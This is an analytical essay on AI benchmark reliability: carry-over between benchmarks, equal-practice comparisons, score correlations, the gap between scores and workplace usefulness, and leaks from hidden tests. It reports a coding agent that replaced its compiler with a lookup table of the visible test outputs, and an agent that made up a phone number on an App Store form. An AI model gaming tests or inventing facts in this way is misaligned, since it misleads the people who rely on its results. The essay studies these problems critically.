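That ratio is uncertain because 17.5 points on 40 tasks is only seven extra tasks. If three of those were luck, the ratio would be about 0.6. Of the five, Toolathlon shows the highest figure but is the least independent of the training tasks, because it inspired them and some used the same tool software. Before reinforcement learning, the model also learned to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6, which may account for some of the improvement.

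Still, both software scores rose even though the training collection contained no software engineering. The model seems to have picked up better working habits. On SWE-Bench Pro, it ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. Defenders of benchmarks have this sort of carry-over in mind, since checking one's work is useful in almost any task.

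In the second experiment, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used reinforcement learning to train the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks. Of these, 1,000 had the format of SWE-bench and 700 that of Terminal-Bench. The model earned partial credit for each hidden check it passed, but on the SWE-bench-style tasks it got nothing if it broke a feature that had worked before. It improved on all six outside benchmarks:

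| Benchmark | How it differs from the training | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same format, new harness | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features to build | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 |
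| SWE-Marathon | Projects lasting hours, new harness | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 |

DeepSWE gained more than twice as much as SWE-Bench Pro, which suggests that the model did not mainly learn the quirks of two formats. If it had, the benchmarks in those formats should have gained the most. However, the many faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro may have limited how far its score could rise. Surge collected the training tasks before DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and the two newest Terminal-Bench versions came out, so the tasks can't have targeted those tests. Pooled across these newer tests, the improvement is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), though some individual results rest on few tasks. For example, SWE-Marathon's 20-point gain comes from solving four more tasks out of 20.

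Surge AI sells training tasks, so it benefits if customers believe that a small, carefully written set improves a model broadly. The benchmarks are also limited evidence of broad improvement, because the training rewarded passing automatic checks and coding benchmarks generally grade the same way. A model that got better at passing such checks would improve on all six benchmarks, even if it still wrote code like the pop-up window in Erdil's example, which passes the test but loses the user's text.

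The researchers compared attempts from before and after training. Before training, the median failed attempt at DeepSWE already passed 86% of the checks for the requested feature. On tasks that only the trained model solved, it implemented the whole request and based its tests on the requirements instead of its own code. These are real improvements, but the researchers chose the examples from the trained model's new successes, so they don't show how often it behaved this way.

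Whether gains carry over also depends on how a model is trained. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares models trained only on mathematics problems. Those trained by reinforcement learning also did well outside mathematics, but those trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means copying example solutions, did not. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents in one of four simulated settings, including an online shop and a box-pushing puzzle. Performance in unfamiliar settings was closely related to how much information the training setting presented and how much planning it required.

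Gains from targeting one benchmark carry over to others to varying degrees. Training on Chatbot Arena data is at the low end, since it helped a model on ArenaHard and hardly any other benchmarks. To guess a benchmark's carry-over in advance, shash42 suggests imagining a model trained on similar tasks until it scores 90%, then asking what it still couldn't do.

### Giving every model the same practice

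Outsiders seldom know what a released model was trained on, so they usually can't calculate how much of a gain made for one test carries over to others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got around this with Hardt's remedy, which is to give every model the same practice before the test so that differences in earlier practice matter less.

Researchers tested 56 open base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They compared models released before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report mixing question-and-answer data into pre-training or choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers call this "training on the test task". *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more systematic version, in which software rates a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark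 questions, and a model trained on those ratings then filters the whole collection. A lab can therefore target a benchmark even in pre-training, without including its questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared older and newer models pre-trained with the same amount of compute. The newer ones led by seven points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

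The newer models' lead could also be produced artificially. Fine-tuning a copy of each older model created a gap between the copies and the originals similar to the one between new and old models. Fine-tuning both groups further closed the gap again.

The GSM8K result doesn't show that the newer models' lead was fake. Training on 600,000 mathematics examples may teach a model to do mathematics, and a model that could already do mathematics was better for anyone who used it without further training.

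The evidence from MMLU is more damaging. The test usually lists four lettered options, and the model answers with a letter. The researchers also tried a version without listed options, in which they checked which of the four answers the model rated as the most likely continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead in that version. Two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, normally use the version without letters, and the newer models led on them only after the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options. The newer models had apparently become better at lettered multiple choice without gaining knowledge. This improvement carried over to other lettered tests but not to the same questions without listed options. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, since they should have helped in both versions.

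Giving every model the same practice also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved 21. By the researchers' measure, the improvement since November 2023 in scores for the same amount of computing was only a sixth as large as it had appeared.

These findings are about models from 2024 and earlier, all small by today's standards. Current frontier models have no trouble picking a letter on multiple-choice questions, and agentic coding might be quite different, as Surge AI's results suggest.

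Wang and Heckel applied the idea to more recent models and found that the lead of some models fine-tuned for mathematics nearly vanished after equal practice. They didn't use a practice set because the choice of examples can change the result. On one mathematics test, accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on which examples a model practised on. They gave each model one question with its answer, then had it attempt the test questions many times and rewarded it for agreeing with its own most common answer. The model never saw the answers to the other questions. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent advantage, so their training had evidently added something that brief practice couldn't.

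### Potential and readiness

Zhang and colleagues gave 61 open models equal practice on 24 benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks would then rank the models more similarly. Two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average before practice (a Kendall's tau of 0.52) and about 88% afterwards (0.76). Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics tests agreed only modestly before practice (0.55), which raised their agreement to 0.84.

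Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from uneven preparation rather than from models having different strengths. Identical training could simply make the models more alike, so the researchers also measured how well the base models, without any practice, predicted text written in 2025, after all of the models had been released. This ranking agreed well with the rankings after practice (0.78), so the practice appears to have brought out differences that already existed.

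Zhang and colleagues say that their method measures a model's potential, while an ordinary test measures its readiness for use. An insurer that plans to fine-tune a model on its own claims data should care about potential. A customer who subscribes to a model and uses it as is needs readiness, so the lab's preparation is part of what they are buying. But that preparation is worth paying for only if it improves the model's performance on the customer's own tasks.

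Giving every model the same practice before a test takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, each the best of three training attempts, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. Doing the same for a modern agentic test would take far more compute. Mehta and colleagues needed 64 high-end graphics processors to train one model on 1,700 tasks in the coding experiment. Many benchmarks also come without practice material.

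Testers usually can't use this method on closed models, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights and the owner keeps those private. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but others make it difficult, and Zhang and colleagues think the company is at fault in those cases. Even with access, a tester might not be able to make the comparison fair. If a lab has trained its model on thousands of proprietary tasks, the tester would need similar tasks to bring rival models up to the same standard.

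### What correlated scores can show

Outsiders studying closed models mostly have to rely on test scores. If each lab gamed a few tests, its models would stand out on those tests but not on the others.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared individual benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a subject, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs from different subjects. Epoch AI's capabilities index now combines 41 benchmarks into one scale.

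In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied 12 benchmarks that the company Artificial Analysis runs under a single harness. Among the 96 model configurations with complete results in July 2026, one underlying factor accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, though its data come from the same company. Gaming confined to single tests therefore can't explain most of the differences between models.

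These figures don't rule out broader gaming. A skill at taking tests that helps with every benchmark in the same format would produce much the same correlations, as would Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where labs improve each ability separately.

As an example, suppose a model's score on any automatically graded test is the sum of three unrelated parts: ability, a knack for satisfying automatic graders, and something peculiar to that test. Across models, these parts have variances of 4, 4 and 2. Any two such tests will correlate at

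(4 + 4) / (4 + 4 + 2) = 0.8.

Now take a test that people grade, where the knack doesn't help. Its scores have a variance of only 4 + 2 = 6, and ability is all it shares with the automatic tests, so it correlates with each of them at

4 / √(10 × 6) ≈ 0.52.

If there were no such knack and ability had a variance of 8, both figures would be 0.8. The automatic tests correlate equally well with each other in either case, so comparing them can't show which case is real.

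The benchmarks in Zhu's study are more varied, and include science questions, terminal work and office tasks. Scores on the practical benchmarks correlate with scores on the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. A trick for answering lettered multiple-choice questions wouldn't help with terminal work, but being generally good at short, self-contained tasks with clear instructions might help with nearly all of these benchmarks.

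Correlations between benchmarks are also higher when the models compared were released years apart, because, as Epoch AI warns, such models will rank the same way on almost any test. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Newer models are more capable, but their makers have also had longer to prepare them for well-known tests, and the correlations don't separate these two effects. If every new generation gained five undeserved points on every benchmark, the scores would correlate even more strongly.

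Zhu tried to remove the trend by adjusting every score for release date. The main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error included no fall at all. Zhu also predicted scores on one benchmark from the other 11. For the practical benchmarks, using several factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a simple average. This modest advantage disappeared when Zhu used a different family of statistical models. A single index may therefore miss some of the information in benchmarks, but that information could reflect either real specialisation or uneven preparation.

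Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that labs optimise for known benchmarks and train on overlapping data, and that either practice could create correlations between scores. On four older tests, the main factor's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on. Krakauer links this drop to the arrival of specialised reasoning models. But the later group had only four models, and Zhu's larger and more recent sample still shows one dominant factor.

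More benchmarks of the usual kind won't show whether gains on one test carry over to others. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham suggested keeping two hidden tests in unrelated fields, such as routine office work and video games, and watching whether models improve on both at once. Burnham acknowledged that a lab might happen to have bought a training environment that closely resembles one of the hidden tests.

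## Whether public benchmarks overstate or understate usefulness at work

An improvement that shows up on every benchmark may still not show up at work, because benchmarks leave out much of what people do there. Benchmark makers need to grade every answer the same way, so they write precise instructions. At work, a manager might ask for "a short note on why sales fell" without having decided which sales matter or what would count as a good answer.

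Training adds to this mismatch, because labs can give models much more practice at precise requests than at vague ones. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that Harbor, a popular platform for running benchmarks, is also a platform for reinforcement learning.

### A test and a job with different mixes of tasks

Suppose 90% of the tasks in a test are well specified and 10% are open-ended, while in a certain job the shares are 40% and 60%. Two models take the test and then do the job:

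| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on well-specified tasks | 80% | 60% |
| Success on open-ended tasks | 30% | 75% |
| Score on the test | 75% | 61.5% |
| Success at the job | 50% | 69% |

The test overstates A's usefulness by 25 points, understates B's by 7.5, and ranks A first although B is much better at the job. Neither lab has gamed anything. The size and direction of the error come from multiplying two differences:

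test score − success at the job = (well-specified share of the test − well-specified share of the job) × (success on well-specified tasks − success on open-ended tasks)

For A, this is 0.5 × 50 = 25 points, and for B it is 0.5 × (−15) = −7.5 points. The two models would be equally good at a job in which about 69% of the tasks were well specified. If the share is higher, an employer should choose A.

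An employer who knew a model's success rates on open-ended tasks and on other tasks could recalculate its score for any job's mix of the two. But if only ten of a benchmark's 100 tasks were open-ended, a 30% success rate on those ten would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Many benchmarks have no open-ended tasks.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) covers harder and more open-ended tasks than METR's earlier tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on tasks that a program can check. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

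METR (2026) also called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". After studying research at Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to more complex work.

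Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its own capabilities index, on tasks that its staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can fall short of that standard and still save an employee time, so this result is better evidence against replacing staff with models than against having staff use them.

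### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

The best evidence that public benchmarks overstate usefulness comes from software, because project maintainers already decide which changes are good enough to accept. SWE-bench Verified relies on automatic tests instead. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its tasks, but when METR's staff read some of its changes, they found problems with documentation, test coverage and code quality.

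The staff weren't maintainers of those projects, so METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, along with 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted years earlier, and weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

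After this adjustment, the five models scored 24 points lower on average with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to accept, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the bug. Maintainers care about conventions because other people will have to work on the code for years. Somebody who wants a script to run once might not care, so the tests overstate the models' usefulness by less for that person.

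METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%, which would cut the 24-point gap roughly in half. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found faulty tests, so a rate well above one in 27 is plausible.

The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The evidence that the gap was widening was weak and depended on which models METR included.

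Cognition's FrontierCode, which grades code by maintainers' standards, may narrow this gap. According to *FrontierCode* (2026), an article about the first version, Cognition reports that the benchmark wrongly accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition sells a coding agent and made the comparison itself.

### Programs whose parts don't work together

Maintainers judge style as well as function, but tests can also miss code that doesn't work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or an operating system's core. Each agent got a description of the program and tests that it could run as often as it liked. These visible tests mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the description required.

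Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored far lower on the hidden ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests with each of the three search methods researchers used to guide it. In one database, every feature worked by itself and the program passed all the visible tests, but it passed only 35% of the hidden tests because the part that grouped results couldn't find columns that another part had added.

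The largest gaps grew with the size of the program, with the gap at the 90th percentile rising by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small programs also had large gaps. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

Outright cheating was rare, but it could greatly inflate the visible score. One agent had to write a compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run. It had already produced a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then found that it could score higher by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing their outputs in a table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method kept it because it had the higher visible score.

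Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which usually means exploiting a flaw in the grading. That label is too broad, because an honest agent can also do worse on the hidden tests when making features work together is harder than building them separately. Giving agents visible tests of combined features had mixed results. It cut the gap for one database from 35 points to nine but raised the gap for the compiler task by 25. Whatever the cause, the program is less useful than it looks to a customer who relies on the visible score.

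The researchers also tested a compiler that Anthropic had built with Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled more than 97% of the valid programs that combined features, but it also accepted many invalid ones, such as programs that define the same variable twice. Its developers had relied on a test suite that contained only valid programs. Programmers often make mistakes, so a compiler that fails to report them is much less helpful.

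In an earlier experiment by the same group, models rewrote small programs that run on AI chips. In 73.8% of attempts, the rewritten program ran faster on its own but didn't speed up the training of a complete AI model. Some of these gains may have been real but too small to affect overall training speed, which is still disappointing for anyone paying to train a model.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

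A benchmark score usually gives the chance that a model succeeds in one attempt. A company that wants to automate a routine task also needs to know whether the model will succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures this with 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It arranges the questions in groups of four close variants and runs each question six times.

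They then estimated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, making 16 correct answers in a row. For example, if a model got a question right in five of six runs, the chance that four runs picked at random were all correct is one in three. Multiplying the four questions' chances gives the figure for the group. These are results for five of the 18 models:

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct 16 times out of 16 |
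|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

Astra leads Opus 5.5 by less than seven points on a single try, but by 29 on the stricter measure. Both of Opus's scores are accurate, but the single-try score matters more to a person who reads every answer, while the stricter one matters more to a company that runs the model unattended.

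Opus 5.5 would have given 16 correct answers only about 23% of the time if its mistakes had been spread randomly across the questions. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated in certain questions. Across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Users can learn to avoid the questions a model always gets wrong, but occasional mistakes are harder to plan for.

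These percentages don't show how often models fail at ordinary work. The test includes only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it has far more awkward questions than ordinary work does. People aren't perfectly consistent either. One person answering once got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did, and all four people who tried a question got it right for only 63% of questions.

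Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, which suggests that text benchmarks overstate how well models will do at jobs that involve looking at a screen. Kapoor and colleagues found the same weakness in their survey of long agent projects, where agents did well at carefully organised coding but were unreliable at using software through its windows and buttons.

### Why scores can also be too low

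Some benchmark scores are too low because the tasks are faulty. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were flawed, and OpenAI later found a much higher figure in its own audit. OpenAI attributes such faults partly to the fact that the tasks come from real projects, where people often settle the details of a change in long discussions.

Newly written questions can also be flawed. Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups of original questions. At least three of four people had solved the starting question in each group, but the researchers discarded 115 groups after a closer audit found ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or unfaithful variants.

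Tight reasoning budgets also lower scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5's chance of 16 correct answers was 35.3% at a low reasoning setting and 67.6% at the highest. Gemini 4 Carbon's rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures, so a larger budget won't fix poor performance on every job.

The problem gets worse with long projects. Anthropic's compiler cost about $20,000 to build, and no benchmark maker could afford hundreds of such runs for every new model. Benchmarks therefore consist mostly of shorter, cheaper tasks and can miss what a model could do for a customer willing to pay more.

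Weak harnesses have a similar effect. An agent may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, hits a rate limit, or finds a button that doesn't respond to simulated clicks. A person could deal with any of these in a minute, but a benchmark with hundreds of tasks usually has nobody available to help. The resulting score may understate how useful the agent is in jobs where someone can step in, but an agent that works alone overnight will meet the same obstacles.

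Finally, a test can be too easy to register progress. METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if its suite includes enough tasks that the model fails. Cotra (2026) describes a shortage of such tasks in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than twice the previous model's, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

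The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests could hardly distinguish a model at the bottom of that range from one at the top, which could handle tasks 12 times as long. METR has since added longer tasks.

### An app that an agent published by itself, almost

Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts one long task in the real world and people read the record of what it did. They started by asking an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Coding benchmarks had provided good reason to think that a model could write the app, but much less evidence about whether it could obtain the right certificates, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and deal with the review.

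The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four times, it was because Apple's rules required a person or the agent's software had crashed. The fifth was avoidable: the agent lost track of where it had stored its login details. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing because spammers could use the same method to submit apps in bulk.

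An ordinary benchmark could easily have recorded this run as a failure. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. The rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. If a benchmark had stopped the run at $100, or had no one available to press the buttons that Apple requires a person to press, the agent would have scored zero after doing nearly all the work.

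But the agent's success was incomplete. The app had a sound switch that did nothing, and its picture in the store had formatting errors. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for one. Apple approved the app anyway, so poor work can pass even a real-world test. This was also a single run with a deliberately simple app, and the agent never had to respond to objections from Apple's reviewers.

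Kapoor and colleagues admit that such evaluations are hard to repeat and can't rank models reliably, because luck may affect the results more than the difference between two agents does. The evaluations are good for showing that an agent can do a task, but an employer who wants to know how often it will succeed still needs many attempts.

### Timing people at work

Usefulness also depends on how much effort a person needs to put in. Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand, and a model gets it right half the time. If instructing the model and checking its answer takes ten minutes, and the programmer starts again by hand whenever it fails, the average time is

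10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes,

which saves a third of the time. If instructing and checking takes 40 minutes, the average is 70 minutes, and the programmer would be better off without the model. Its benchmark score is 50% in both cases.

METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers down. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could solve roughly half of SWE-bench Verified. METR later said the slowdown was slightly less surprising given its finding that maintainers would reject many of those solutions.

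That result is now mostly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand, which would have shown the largest time savings. Others did unrelated work while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task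 had taken.

An independent analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Neither estimate accounts for the tasks and people missing from the trial. In its own summary, METR (2026) says that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

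METR therefore tried a different design, in which everyone does the same task. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

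This is good evidence that newer models are more useful to people as well as better at benchmarks. But it compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. The task also suits current models, because anyone can time a program to see whether it has got faster. A pilot in which people had to choose a research topic might show a much smaller difference.

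Individual speed also differs from a company's output. Epoch AI analysed changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex tool and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. AI models estimated how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, so the figure is rough.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than they raised the companies' software output. Where companies used AI agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. A benchmark can correctly measure how well a model codes and still overstate the model's value to a company whose reviewers are already busy.

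### Predicting the direction of the error

Overstatement and understatement have different causes, so a buyer can often guess the direction of the error by comparing the job with the test:

| Feature of the job | Likely error in the score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vague requests that call for judgement | Too high | Labs can train and test models more easily on precise tasks |
| Large systems whose parts must work together | Too high | Tests often check one part at a time |
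| Standards that only a person can judge, such as clear code | Too high | Automatic tests ignore them |
| Many repetitions with nobody checking | Too high | The score describes a single attempt |
| A person available to answer questions and clear obstacles | Too low | Most benchmarks leave the model to work alone |
| More time or money per task than in the test | Too low | Some failures come from running out of either |
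| Valid solutions that the test's grader would reject | Too low | The model loses credit for good work |

A programmer who wants to speed up a slow program, and who will time the result, can probably expect a model to be more useful than its benchmark score suggests. A company that wants an agent to process scanned invoices overnight should expect it to be less useful, because although the requests may be precise, the agent has to read images and repeat the task thousands of times without help.

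Many jobs have features from both groups, and the evidence provides no formula for combining their effects. An employer can instead test the model on recent work. If the model succeeds on about half of 30 typical tasks, the standard error is about nine points. That is too imprecise to choose between models with similar success rates, but it would usually reveal a 25-point error like model A's.

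## Whether a private test stays sound and can be checked

An employer who tries a model on 30 recent tasks has made a small private test, but has also sent all 30 tasks to the company that owns the model. Anyone who keeps a test secret faces this problem. People who want labs to rely on hidden tests may be wrong to assume that the tests stay hidden, and people who want openness may be wrong to assume that nobody can check a test without reading it.

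### Sending the questions to the company being tested

The owner of a closed model may log the test questions sent to the model, but testers can run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers.

A log of the questions doesn't include the answer key, so the damage depends on how hard the answers are to work out. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. People took an average of 2.7 minutes per puzzle, so a few employees could write an answer key for 120 logged puzzles in a day. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, so a key to those problems would cost much more, though still little by a frontier lab's standards.

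ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI tests, divides its tasks into sets with different levels of protection. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the sizes for its puzzle games:

| Set | Games | Who can see them | Use | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | Showing what the test is like | Labs can train on them |
| Semi-private | 55 | ARC Prize, and the servers of companies whose models it tests | Official scores for commercial models | A company might keep the questions |
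| Fully private | 55 | ARC Prize and a few partners | Deciding its prize competition | A partner might leak them |

The fully private set has the best-protected questions, but it is for programs that run without contacting an outside company. It therefore can't be used to test closed frontier models, whose scores people argue about most.

For the semi-private set, ARC Prize requires each company to agree not to retain any test data. It admits that some data could still leak, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also turns off web search during tests, since a model might type a secret question into a search engine. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath because looking up published mathematics is a legitimate way to solve the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

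These protections can change a score or prevent one altogether. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports that a system built on commercial models solved 76.1% of the public puzzles and 72.9% of the semi-private ones. OpenAI's no-retention mode, which disables tool calling, and an unstable connection to OpenAI's servers during the official run may each explain part of the difference.

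*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and ARC Prize didn't want to hand over its questions. As a result, ARC Prize's leaderboard had no score for one of the leading models.

ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. If the public puzzles are easier and models gradually do almost as well on the semi-private ones, the semi-private set may have leaked. This check is fairly weak. A score of 73% on 120 puzzles has a standard error of about four points, and the three-point gap ARC Prize accepts for ARC-AGI-2 is smaller than that. A leak that raised both scores equally also wouldn't change the gap.

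The comparison also requires knowing which set is harder. The March 2026 paper on ARC-AGI-3 describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, but ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Under that policy, ARC Prize accepts a difference of up to 15 points between the two scores, so a good deal of leakage could go unnoticed.

### Secret questions in a familiar format

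A lab can prepare for a hidden test without seeing any of its questions if the public examples are similar enough to them. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, think this has happened to the first two ARC-AGI tests, by accident or on purpose. The tests represent colours as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model had evidently learned the format. Chollet and colleagues believe that knowing the format helps models solve the puzzles, but say they can't tell by how much.

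To address this, ARC-AGI-3 uses public games that are deliberately unlike its private ones. Its designers also tested how far preparation for known games carries over to others by hiring researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then trying the harnesses on the rest of the public set. A harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it.

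Later models may still have benefited because their developers knew what kind of test to expect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. The article suggests that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, because the format was public during the model's development. That is a guess, and the results may differ because the two tests require different skills.

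### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch didn't say so. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score of about 25% on FrontierMath. A new version of Epoch's paper that day thanked OpenAI for its support but didn't mention that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and answers.

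That came out in January 2025, after the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. Epoch had told them not to put the problems in emails or shared online editors, to avoid leaks. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the comments, saying that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder or revealing OpenAI's access until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material.

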